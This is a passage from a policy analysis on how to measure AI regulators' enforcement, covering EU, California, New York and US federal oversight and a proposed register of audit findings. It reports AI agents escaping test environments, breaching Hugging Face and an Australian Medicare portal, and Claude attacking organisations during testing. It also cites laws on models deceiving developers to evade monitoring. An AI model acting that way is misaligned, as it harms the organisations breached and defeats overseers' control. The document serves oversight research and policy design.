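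A proper test would therefore compare many regulators. Researchers could record the four indicators for every state agency that enforces the same federal law, then use random inspections to measure violations over the next two years. If the indicators work, violations should rise most where penalty ratios had fallen and repeat findings had increased. The studies of paper mills and of Florida show that penalties can affect compliance, but neither tested whether an outsider could have used all four indicators to identify a failing regulator in advance.

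## What the public record of AI oversight contains

Mine safety analysts can draw on decades of citations with recorded dates, but the record for AI developers is only months old. California's law on the most advanced models took effect in January 2026, the European Union gained the power to enforce its rules in August, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. As of early December 2026, the EU had sent questions to developers but had not announced a finding against any. Most of what the public knows about safety failures at AI companies therefore comes from the companies themselves.

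### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets rules for providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and adds duties for models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. The office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the provider to act, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) sets out the procedure for fines. These steps correspond fairly well to the stages a finding goes through at a mine.

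| Stage | Equivalent under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Inspection | Request for information, or evaluation of the model |
| Written finding | Preliminary findings, with at least 21 days for the provider to reply |
| Request for correction | Request to comply or to reduce a risk |
| Escalation | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
| Sanction | Fine |
| Closure | Decision to close the case, or to accept binding commitments |

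Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to a company that ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer. The law sets no lower limit for these cases, although Christoph gives one of 1%. The first EU fine could therefore punish a bad answer instead of an unsafe model, and an analyst should count the two kinds of fine separately.

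Preliminary findings are accusations that the provider can still rebut. The Commission confirms a violation when it decides to impose a fine, so the same document can contain both the finding and the fine. If analysts counted only violations confirmed this way, the penalty ratio would always be 100%, no matter how many cases the Commission had dropped.

So far the public record consists of requests for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that the requests mostly concerned safety and copyright, and that the Commission did not name the recipients.

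The Commission has been more open about two companies. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The AI Office sent both companies requests for information in October after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The office evidently lacked a reliable count of the incidents, since its questions, as reported in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), cover how many occurred, where the EU was affected and how the companies changed their safety practices.

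*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Whether the incidents broke the law is also disputed, because the act exempts research and both happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the exemption applies, counts of violations will omit two of the year's best-known AI safety failures.

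The act also lets the Commission end a case without deciding whether the company broke the law. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, a provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce that risk. The Commission may then make the commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph likens this procedure to EU competition cases, in which companies offer remedies and avoid a formal finding of infringement. The procedure is the closest equivalent in AI law to a settlement without admission of fault.

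If a provider breaks its commitments, the European Commission may reopen proceedings. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had a similar remedy against defendants who broke their promise not to deny its allegations, but never used it. The European Commission can impose a fine within five years of a violation, and each request for information or other investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years (longer if a court case intervenes). The record will be informative only if it shows both the commitments and what happened to providers that broke them.

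Neither Article 101 nor the implementing regulation requires the Commission to publish its decisions, and the regulation protects business secrets. The Commission may publish them anyway, as it has published preliminary findings under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. Sanctions may also be slow to appear. The Commission opened several cases against large platforms soon after that law's rules took effect, but none of the early ones produced a fine in the first year. A year without AI fines would therefore be weak evidence about whether enforcement is credible.

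Two other features of the EU system will complicate any count. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the number of models under full supervision will jump then for a reason unrelated to safety. Christoph points out that the AI Office can also start what the act calls a structured dialogue with a provider before it requests any measures. Problems resolved in those talks may leave no public entry, as happened with problems that US regulators handled through unpublished warning letters to airlines.

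### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. The number of regulated companies is uncertain because developers do not always disclose how much computing they use. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to be frontier developers in late January 2026, and only OpenAI was known to be a large one.

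Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) list three kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, if this results in death or injury;
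- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.

The statute adds a fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

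These definitions leave a lot out. Nobody has reported a death or injury from the break-in at Hugging Face, so California's mandatory record probably would not include it unless it fits the fourth category. Lawmakers narrowed the scope late in the process. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill lists amendments that limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

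The public will not see the reports that companies file. The California Legislature exempted them from the state's public records law, along with the summaries that large developers submit about risks from their internal use of models. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information. Anonymised totals can't show whether one company had repeated incidents, because ten incidents at one company produce the same figure as one incident at each of ten companies. According to Fisher Phillips, the Attorney General must also publish yearly summaries of whistleblower reports. These summaries could reveal whether employees see problems that their employers don't report.

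California's penalties should be easier to trace, since the Attorney General has to seek them in court. A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this group. The EU's maximum for the same company would be at least 3%. Any difference between average fines in California and Europe would therefore mostly reflect their statutes.

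A developer can be penalized for failing to publish a required document or report an incident, making a false statement, or not following its own published safety framework. Because developers write their own frameworks, each one sets part of the rule that applies to it. A developer can be caught breaking a promise to test every model for a named danger before release, but almost never a promise to "consider appropriate testing", so the developer with the better framework may end up with more violations.

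New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it has produced no data yet. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required safety frameworks and transparency reports as identical to those in California's law. But New York requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident occurred, so a slow internal investigation can still delay the report.

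Each report must give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly and note whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, according to IRMI. The list does not include the date the problem was corrected. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. The office can accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for reporting, according to Davis Polk. If it does, some incidents could move from the state's record to a federal one, which would lower the state's total without any change in safety.

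New York's law may be better suited to finding repeat offenders. The maximum penalty rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones (New York Law Journal, 2025), so the state has a reason to track violations by company. Fisher Phillips reported that the act, as Hochul first signed it in December 2025, also requires developers to register with the state. A public register would show how many companies the law covers, which is still guesswork in California. The new office will enforce some provisions and the Attorney General others, so an analyst will need to combine cases from both.

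### Federal investigations and testing in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the US ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026. The investigation became public on September 30, when Walker (2026) described it in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. Two weeks later, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency had subpoenaed both companies. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas but declined to comment further, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The subpoenas sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic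 over rogue AI safety incidents*. Later in October, Axios reported that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives.

A subpoena is a request for evidence, so this case doesn't yet add to a count of violations. If it ends in a settlement, the terms should be public, because the FTC normally publishes its proposed consent orders for comment. If the agency drops the case, it may say nothing, so the public record can omit investigations that led nowhere. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, so the lack of a fine in a first case wouldn't be a sign of leniency. It can seek fines once a company breaks an existing order or a specific rule.

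The least transparent source is the federal government's testing of models before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes how this testing became what it calls a licensing system in practice. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and let them return on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

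Anthropic's withdrawal is one of the few entries in the AI record with both a start and an end date. The restriction lasted 19 days, but the dates don't establish whether Anthropic corrected a problem in that time or the government changed its mind.

In November 2026 The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the testing framework, so outsiders can't calculate how many models the government tested, what share had problems or how many of those problems developers fixed. The known interventions are also unrepresentative, because they became public by affecting a product people were using or expecting. If testers found a dangerous flaw and the developer repaired it before release, the public would probably never hear of it, even though such a case would be good evidence that testing worked.

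Some of this secrecy is legitimate. A detailed report on how a model can help with a cyberattack could itself help an attacker. But the government could publish the number of tests, the number of serious problems and the time developers took to fix them without describing the problems.

### What developers disclose themselves

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16, 2026, according to Fortune's report that month, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with some independence, such as running code or using websites. Most of the cases dated from May or June.

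The most recent months in any such list are incomplete, because companies need time to detect an incident, investigate it and decide whether to disclose it. This is similar to censoring, except that the missing cases do not appear in the data at all. The list therefore does not establish that OpenAI's agents behaved better after June. A chart by date of disclosure would mislead in the other direction, because the agents would appear to get worse in the months when the company was publishing its backlog.

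In June an OpenAI agent breached a web portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". To judge whether OpenAI was slow to report the breach, an analyst would also need to know when the company discovered it, because discovery in June would mean it kept quiet for months, while discovery in September would mean its monitoring was weak.

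Disclosures like these are valuable, and some embarrass the companies that make them. But they differ from audit findings because nobody independent has matched the incident to a requirement or checked the correction. A reported incident may not have broken any rule, and some violations cause no incident, such as skipping a required safety test on a model that turns out to be harmless.

The number of disclosures also depends on how hard a company looks for incidents and how many it chooses to reveal. Suppose developer A has 20 incidents in a year, detects 18 and publishes them all. Developer B has 40, detects 12 and publishes 6. B looks safer because it published a third as many incidents as A, although it had twice as many. Counting each disclosure as a violation would punish A for monitoring better and being more honest.

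Regulators can turn self-reports into usable findings by checking them. The Federal Aviation Administration did this with Boeing's voluntary disclosures, which it handled as cases of noncompliance. The EU's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic could start a similar process. Organisations that an agent has broken into can also help, because their own logs may confirm or contradict the developer's account of when the breach began and what the agent did.

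Developers also publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, partly because California law now requires it. These documents describe what a company plans to do and what its own tests found. Civil society groups and researchers argued in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the EU's most demanding obligations rest on such self-declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify these declarations, for example by checking how much computing power a company used or whether its test results are accurate.

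### Trackers and independent audits

Several outside groups check whether developers keep their safety promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on commitments they had made to the Biden administration. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

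The researchers could score only what companies had made public, and a company has good reasons not to publish details of its defences, so a zero doesn't mean that its security was poor. The scores measure disclosure more directly than conduct. They are from 2025, and a single round of scoring can't show whether a company corrected anything.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has published several editions of its AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades the leading developers. The best overall grade in the July 2025 edition was a C+, for Anthropic. The institute has revised its indicators between editions, which makes the grades less useful for detecting trends, because a company's grade can change even if its behaviour doesn't. The grades are also opinions about how good a company's practices are, so a company can get a low grade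 without breaking any rules.

The public record also includes lists of incidents. Bot Mutiny, a website that does not name its writers, keeps a list of cases involving OpenAI's agents, including the Medicare breach and a lawsuit over Hugging Face. Such lists save analysts time and can preserve dates that would otherwise be lost. But they draw mostly on news reports and the companies' own disclosures, so analysts can't use them as an independent check on either.

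No auditor appears to have published a report on a leading AI developer with numbered findings, deadlines for correcting them and a later check on each finding. The research group METR came closer than most in October 2025, when it reviewed Anthropic's own assessment of the risk that its models would sabotage human work. METR agreed with the main conclusion and criticised parts of the argument. Its criticisms are useful, but they can't be counted as findings because METR was judging whether an argument held up, not whether Anthropic had met a requirement.

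At least one audit of an AI regulator has been published. New York City's consumer and worker protection department enforces Local Law 144, which covers employers that use automated hiring tools. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to Braidwood (2026), who runs a company that sells AI compliance services. The city's information line had misrouted 75% of calls about these tools. A department that waits for complaints will find few violations if most complaints never reach it, and the low count will look like good compliance. The same could happen with the complaint and whistleblower channels that the EU's AI Office has just opened.

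### Where the data are missing

The table shows what an analyst using each source would still lack for each of the four indicators as of early December 2026. The missing data may be the numerator, the denominator or the dates.

| Source | Repeat findings | Penalty ratio | Time to close | Settlements without admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Numerator and denominator: no public findings | Numerator and denominator: no public fines or findings | Closing dates: only requests for information so far | Numerator and denominator: no binding commitments announced |
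| California | Numerator: summaries will not name companies | Denominator: incidents are not violations | Both dates: summaries will give aggregated information | Denominator: no public list of investigations |
| New York, from 2027 | Numerator and denominator: no reports yet | Numerator and denominator: no cases yet | Closing dates: reports need not include a correction | Numerator and denominator: no cases yet |
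| FTC | Numerator and denominator: no findings | Numerator: first offences rarely carry a fine | Both dates: the exact start is not public, and the case is open | Denominator: dropped cases may stay secret |
| US pre-release testing | Numerator and denominator: results are secret | Denominator: number of problems found is secret | Both dates, except for Anthropic's withdrawn models | Numerator and denominator: any agreements are secret |
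| Developers' disclosures | Numerator and denominator: incidents are not findings | Numerator and denominator: no sanctions or confirmed violations | Closing dates: nobody outside verifies the correction | Not applicable |
| Outside trackers | Numerator and denominator: scores are not findings | Numerator and denominator: trackers can't impose sanctions | Both dates: grades apply to a whole period | Not applicable |

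## Calculating the indicators for AI developers

Analysts could fill most of these gaps if a regulator or auditor kept a register of confirmed findings against AI developers. No such register appears to exist. Proposals from 2025 and 2026 for auditing AI companies and reporting AI incidents include some of what it would need, and the rest can be taken from older records on mines, banks and aircraft factories.

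### What an entry contains

The table shows an entry for an invented developer whose monitoring system missed some of what its AI agents did. The last column gives the existing practice that each field adapts.

| Field | Example | Existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 2027-014 | Mine citations |
| Developer | The company and its corporate owner | Mine records |
| Model version | Model 4, with monitoring system 2.3 | AI incident reports |
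| Requirement | Promise to log every agent action, in the developer's January 2027 safety framework | Mine citations |
| Severity | High | Mine citations |
| Source | Random audit | FAA cases |
| Start and discovery of the failure | October 2026 (estimated); February 10, 2027 | AI incident reports |
| Date issued | March 1, 2027 | Mine citations |
| Date due | June 1, extended to September 1 | Mine citations |
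| Date the developer reports a repair | October 15 | Bank findings |
| Date verified | December 1 | Mine citations |
| Method of verification | Auditor ran 200 tasks and checked the logs | Bank findings |
| Sanction | None | Mine citations |
| Form of resolution | Verified repair | Bank findings |
| Link to earlier findings | None | FAA rules on repeats |

The requirement field needs the exact wording in force at the time, because developers write their own safety frameworks and can revise them. The field for the form of resolution should show whether a settlement included an admission. It also needs a code for findings that end because the developer retired the model, which records for mines and banks do not have.

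Dates need careful definitions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European Commission's draft templates ask for an incident's end date without defining it. A company could give the day it fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Recording these dates in separate fields avoids the ambiguity, and a label can show whether each is known, estimated or unknown.

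The source of an incident report matters because different channels find different problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A register that relied on developers' automated alerts would miss many of the incidents that people report.

For verification, the OCC's current enforcement manual, *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026), requires a record of who made each correction, when, and what evidence supports the examiners' conclusion that it works. An AI register should also separate an auditor's own tests from a review of the developer's results, since the developer can choose which results to show.

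### What the recent proposals supply

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) give the most detailed design for follow-up in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They worry that AI writes most of the code at leading developers and that staff may approve work they don't understand. In their audits, the people responsible for a piece of research would have to explain it to an independent auditor without help from AI.

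A conditional pass would come with a deadline and a manager responsible for meeting it. After a failure, the company would have to pause the release of any system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the auditors had verified a fix. After repeated failures, a unit could lose its authority to release anything, and the company could have to withdraw earlier releases.

Each audit would be in one of six states: pass, conditional pass, failure, unable to assess, appeal pending or remediation verified. Restrictions would stay in force during an appeal, whereas nursing homes could delay paying a fine by appealing. A register that stored only the current state would no longer show the original failure once auditors verified the remedy, so an analyst needs a dated history of every change to calculate a repeat rate.

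Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that each audit conclusion state the conditions under which it holds and expire when they change. A major release or serious incident would trigger a new review. A register that followed this rule would list a repair as verified only for the versions tested.

Other proposals address the timing and consequences of follow-up. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests auditing an area more than once a year after a serious incident, to confirm that a remedy still works before the company changes the model again. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) includes options for a company to publish its planned corrections and delay releases until it complies. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends reporting deadlines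 from 24 hours to 15 days, depending on severity. It also suggests recording whether a system was audited before release, which would let analysts test whether audited systems have fewer incidents.

OpenAI has already published its response to one set of outside recommendations. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations about experiments on gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and retrain. The experiments tested whether a malicious user could make the model dangerous. OpenAI's model card lists which recommendations it adopted and which it did not. Recommendations are not findings of a violation, and a nondisclosure agreement required OpenAI's approval of METR's account of the review. Still, outsiders can see that OpenAI rejected some of the advice, which is rarely possible with AI audits.

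These proposals mostly concern individual audits and reports. The methods for turning many findings into indicators come from the older fields. They are matching rules, a fixed follow-up period, a count of violations to use as the denominator, and codes that separate repairs from reclassifications.

### Repeat findings when the model changes

A developer can replace a model within months, whereas a mine stays in one place. Sidhu and colleagues list whether a recurring failure is one incident or several as an open problem. A register does not have to settle this question if it records three types of match separately.

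A successor repeat is the same failure in a later model. Suppose auditors find that model 4 helps with a cyberattack if the user splits the request into harmless-looking steps. The developer corrects this, but model 5 does it too. There is good reason to count this as a repeat, because the developer knew about the problem and could have tested for it. But training a new model can bring back a failure for a different reason, and some weaknesses are so common that almost every new model would count. If every developer had a rate near 100%, the rate would be of little use for judging any of them. Auditors may also have become better at finding the failure, so a fair comparison requires running the same test on both models.

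A failed retest occurs when a safeguard passes verification and later fails the same test. This is the clearest evidence that a correction didn't last, because neither the safeguard nor the test has changed. However, a developer can adjust a safeguard to pass a known test without fixing the wider problem. Auditors can add new questions, but they should report results on the old and new questions separately, because a failure on the new ones may only mean that the test was harder. More generally, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want.

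A process repeat is a second instance of the same procedural lapse, such as filing an incident report late or releasing a model without a required sign-off. It doesn't depend on the model version, and an auditor can often establish it from two dates. But trivial lapses are the easiest to find. A developer that files two reports one day late would have as many process repeats as one that twice skips a required safety test, unless the analyst also accounts for severity.

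Counting process repeats can raise a developer's repeat rate substantially. For example, a developer with 20 findings in two years, including two successor repeats, one failed retest and five process repeats, would have a repeat rate of 40% with all three types and 15% without process repeats.

Process repeats are probably the better early sign of lost deterrence, because a penalty can only influence what a company can control. Any developer can file a report on time, but it may not know how to remove a weakness from a model. Similarly, small mandatory penalties for California's wastewater plants reduced late reports but had less effect on pollution that was expensive to prevent. Successor repeats matter more for judging whether the models are safe.

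METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how hard it can be to match criticisms across reports. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from AI that automates research. In November, METR reviewed the same section of the August report. An analyst could check whether a criticism recurred, but the August report covers newer models and makes a new argument. METR also reviewed two versions of the February report, so a register would need to specify which version each criticism was about.

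### Counting days and releases

Time to close can be measured in days, but that doesn't show how many new products a company released while the problem remained. The hypothetical finding about agent logs stayed open for nine months.

| Date in 2027 | Event | Days open | Releases since issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Auditor issues the finding on model 4 | 0 | 0 |
| April 12 | Developer releases model 4.1 | 42 | 1 |
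| July 8 | Developer releases model 5 | 129 | 2 |
| October 15 | Developer reports a repair | 228 | 2 |
| November 9 | Developer releases model 5.1 | 253 | 3 |
| December 1 | Auditor verifies the repair | 275 | 3 |

The finding stayed open for 275 days, which would not be unusual at a bank, where more than a quarter of the OCC's findings stayed open for over two years. In that time, this developer released two models with a failure it knew about and had not repaired, and a third before anyone had checked the repair. A developer that took just as long but released nothing would also have left its customers with the faulty model, but it would not have built new products on the fault.

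The pace in the example is realistic. METR published a review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure of a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter that screens for dangerous content. The gap probably spanned several releases. Yet if Anthropic had fixed it on the day it was discovered, the time to close would be zero, so the register needs the date a failure began as well as the date of the finding.

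A developer can lower its release count by combining several updates, or by changing a model without giving it a new name. A developer that releases a model every 18 months could also leave a finding open for more than a year and still score zero. The register should therefore count every new model or major update that relies on the faulty component, including those that only the company's staff can use. Analysts should always report days as well. The survival curves used for bank findings also work with releases in place of months.

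If a regulator adopted the pause that Bodkin and colleagues propose, no affected system should be released while a failure is open. Any release in that period would be either an exemption, which the register should explain, or a new violation.

### What ten violations can show

A new AI regulator may confirm only a few violations a year. Suppose it has confirmed ten and penalised none. The observed penalty ratio is zero, but the regulator may be willing to penalise some violations and simply not have done so yet. If the true probability of a penalty is p and each case is independent, the chance of seeing no penalties in n cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest value of p that is still reasonably consistent with the data:

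upper 95% bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Violations | Penalties | Upper bound on the true probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 78% |
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 10 | 1 | 39% |
| 30 | 0 | 10% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |

The row with one penalty uses the same reasoning but needs a longer formula. When there are no penalties, a useful shortcut is 3 ÷ n, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends to surgeons who have more than 30 cases. With ten cases it gives 30%, which is a little too high.

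The larger the penalty, the more unpenalized violations it takes to show that enforcement isn't deterring. In the earlier deterrence example, the penalty was 40 and the firm complied only if more than half of findings led to a penalty. Ten violations without a penalty are enough to rule out a rate that high. But if the penalty were 400, a 5% chance of it would be enough to deter the firm, and it would take 59 violations without a penalty to show that the chance was lower. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, so even a small chance of the maximum fine could deter. Several years without a fine would therefore be weak evidence that developers aren't deterred.

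The calculation also assumes the cases are independent. If all ten violations came from two investigations, and the regulator decided each investigation as a whole, there would be only two independent cases and the bound would be 78%. A violation should be counted only after the regulator has had a fair chance to act, for example after two years.

Changes over time are even harder to detect. If a regulator penalised three of ten violations in its first year and one of ten in its second, the ratio would have fallen by two-thirds. But if the four penalties were spread at random over the 20 violations, the second year would have one or none about 29% of the time. A fall from four penalties to none would be stronger evidence of a real change, since chance would produce it only about 4% of the time.

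Evidence from similar regulators can help in estimating the penalty rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for Bayesian estimates, which combine new data with what is already known. Suppose an analyst judges that experience elsewhere is worth as much as ten earlier violations with two penalties. Adding ten new violations with no penalties gives an estimated rate of 2 in 20, or 10%. An analyst who starts from no information must still use judgment, because two common ways of representing ignorance give 8% and 5% for the same ten new violations.

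Winkler and colleagues also warn that using an upper bound to be cautious can backfire. With a fine of $1 million, the 26% bound implies an expected penalty of $260,000 per violation, while an estimate of 8% implies about $80,000. An analyst who used the bound as the estimate could therefore make a weak regulator look about three times as threatening.

The same arithmetic gives the number of random audits needed to find a problem. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if 10% of a developer's projects would fail, 22 audits have a 90% chance of catching at least one failure. If 25% would fail, nine audits are enough. So a small programme can detect widespread failure in its first year, though it can't measure the rate precisely.

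In its first years, a regulator's data can also show whether it verifies repairs, meets its own deadlines and explains its decisions. An auditor can read every case file when there are only ten. If the regulator took no action after a developer repeated a serious violation, that deserves scrutiny, even though one case can't establish a trend.

### Requiring a decision on repeated findings

With so few findings, an automatic penalty after a certain number of repeats would be hard to defend, because how a single entry was classified could decide whether the penalty applied. Bank regulators have used rules that require a decision but leave room for judgment. The FDIC's 2023 policy made examiners justify in writing any decision not to escalate a repeated or uncorrected finding. The OCC's *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2023) set a stronger rule, a presumption in favour of formal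 enforcement when a bank had failed to correct earlier findings, though examiners could depart from it after considering all the circumstances. In certain cases under anti-money-laundering law, the OCC must issue an order.

The FDIC's policy required reasons for holding back, but the OCC has since moved in the other direction. Its August 2026 manual states that escalation "may be appropriate" when a bank doesn't correct a finding in time, and it favours the least intervention reasonably necessary. Supervisors must now explain why they want to keep a special capital requirement on a bank for more than 18 months.

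The OCC also deleted an appendix on banks with "persistent weaknesses". According to ABA Banking Journal (2023), these could include poor ratings for more than three years. A three-year threshold would be far too long for an AI developer. If the computing power used in training doubles every six months, as *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* reports, it grows 64-fold in that time.

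An AI regulator could adapt the FDIC's rule by requiring written reasons, signed by someone senior to the case officer, whenever:

- it has not escalated a repeat finding within 30 days;
- a developer makes a second release while a finding is open;
- it extends the same deadline twice.

In the invented example, the release of model 5 would have required a decision on July 8, almost five months before the finding closed. For high-severity repeat findings, the regulator could also adopt the OCC's former presumption, which would mean issuing a binding order unless it had good reasons not to.

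The main objection is that regulators would lose discretion. They are still learning which AI failures are dangerous and which ones developers can fix, and a rigid rule could push them to punish a company for a weakness that every model shares. Requiring written reasons largely avoids this, because "no developer has a remedy yet" would be an acceptable reason. But writing them takes staff time, and officials may start to copy the same paragraph into every file. A case officer can also avoid the paperwork by deciding that two findings don't match. An outside auditor would therefore need to read a sample of the reasons and a sample of the findings that officials classified as new.

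A mandatory pause in releases would put much more pressure on developers. But *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* warns that a company eager to resume may settle for an inadequate fix. Even the paper's most comprehensive package of options would delay releases only for failures in key areas. A pause makes sense for serious failures, as long as the auditor tests the fix before the pause ends. For most other findings, written reasons are the better starting point until there is enough experience to show which repeat findings are avoidable.

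### Who could keep the register and audit it

The organisation that keeps the register should not be the only one to check it. In the EU, the AI Office could keep it and the European Court of Auditors could examine how the office handles findings. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), reports of serious incidents go to national authorities or the AI Office depending on the type of system, and nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. A shared identifier would at least let the authorities recognise when their files describe the same failure.

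California could build on laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, which create a state registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The registry covers auditors rather than their findings, but the state could require them to file their findings as a condition of registration. The California State Auditor could then check the records. New York's state comptroller has already audited one city's enforcement of an AI law. Other governments may copy California, since Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect its choices to affect AI governance around the world.

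The US federal government has no single AI regulator, so GAO is better placed than any one inspector general to compare agencies. Inspectors general at the Federal Trade Commission and the Commerce Department could still examine their own agencies' cases. GAO would probably need new legal authority to inspect developers' records directly. Congress could grant that authority in a law on AI audits, such as the proposed FRONTIER Act. OpenAI supports the act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

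Private auditors also need oversight, particularly if the companies they audit pay them. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. This body could compare how often each auditor reports findings and how often repairs that the auditor verified later fail.

A register also depends on auditors returning to the same companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed risks from the internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026. Asking the same companies the same questions again would be a good start, but participation is voluntary, and a company with worsening results could drop out.

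### What the public could see

A full entry could show an attacker which safeguard is broken and how to get past it. Most of the fields needed for the indicators are less sensitive. The public version could list the identifier, developer, broad type of requirement, severity, dates, sanction, form of resolution and links to earlier findings. Regulators and auditors would keep the test results and technical details.

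This would go further than some proposals. The most open option in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* is a detailed public report with planned corrections, but the paper's comprehensive package has only a summary made public and recommends keeping the details private. Brundage and colleagues would also allow the public version to be summarised or redacted, while boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full report. A summary is enough to calculate the indicators only if it keeps the company's name, the dates and the links between findings.

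Even the type of requirement a finding concerns can be sensitive while a safeguard is broken. The regulator could therefore withhold the register entry until an auditor has verified the repair or a fixed period, perhaps six months, has passed, whichever comes first. Without the time limit, a developer could keep an embarrassing failure secret by not fixing it. The regulator could extend the period if it gave written reasons, and the total number of open findings would always be public.

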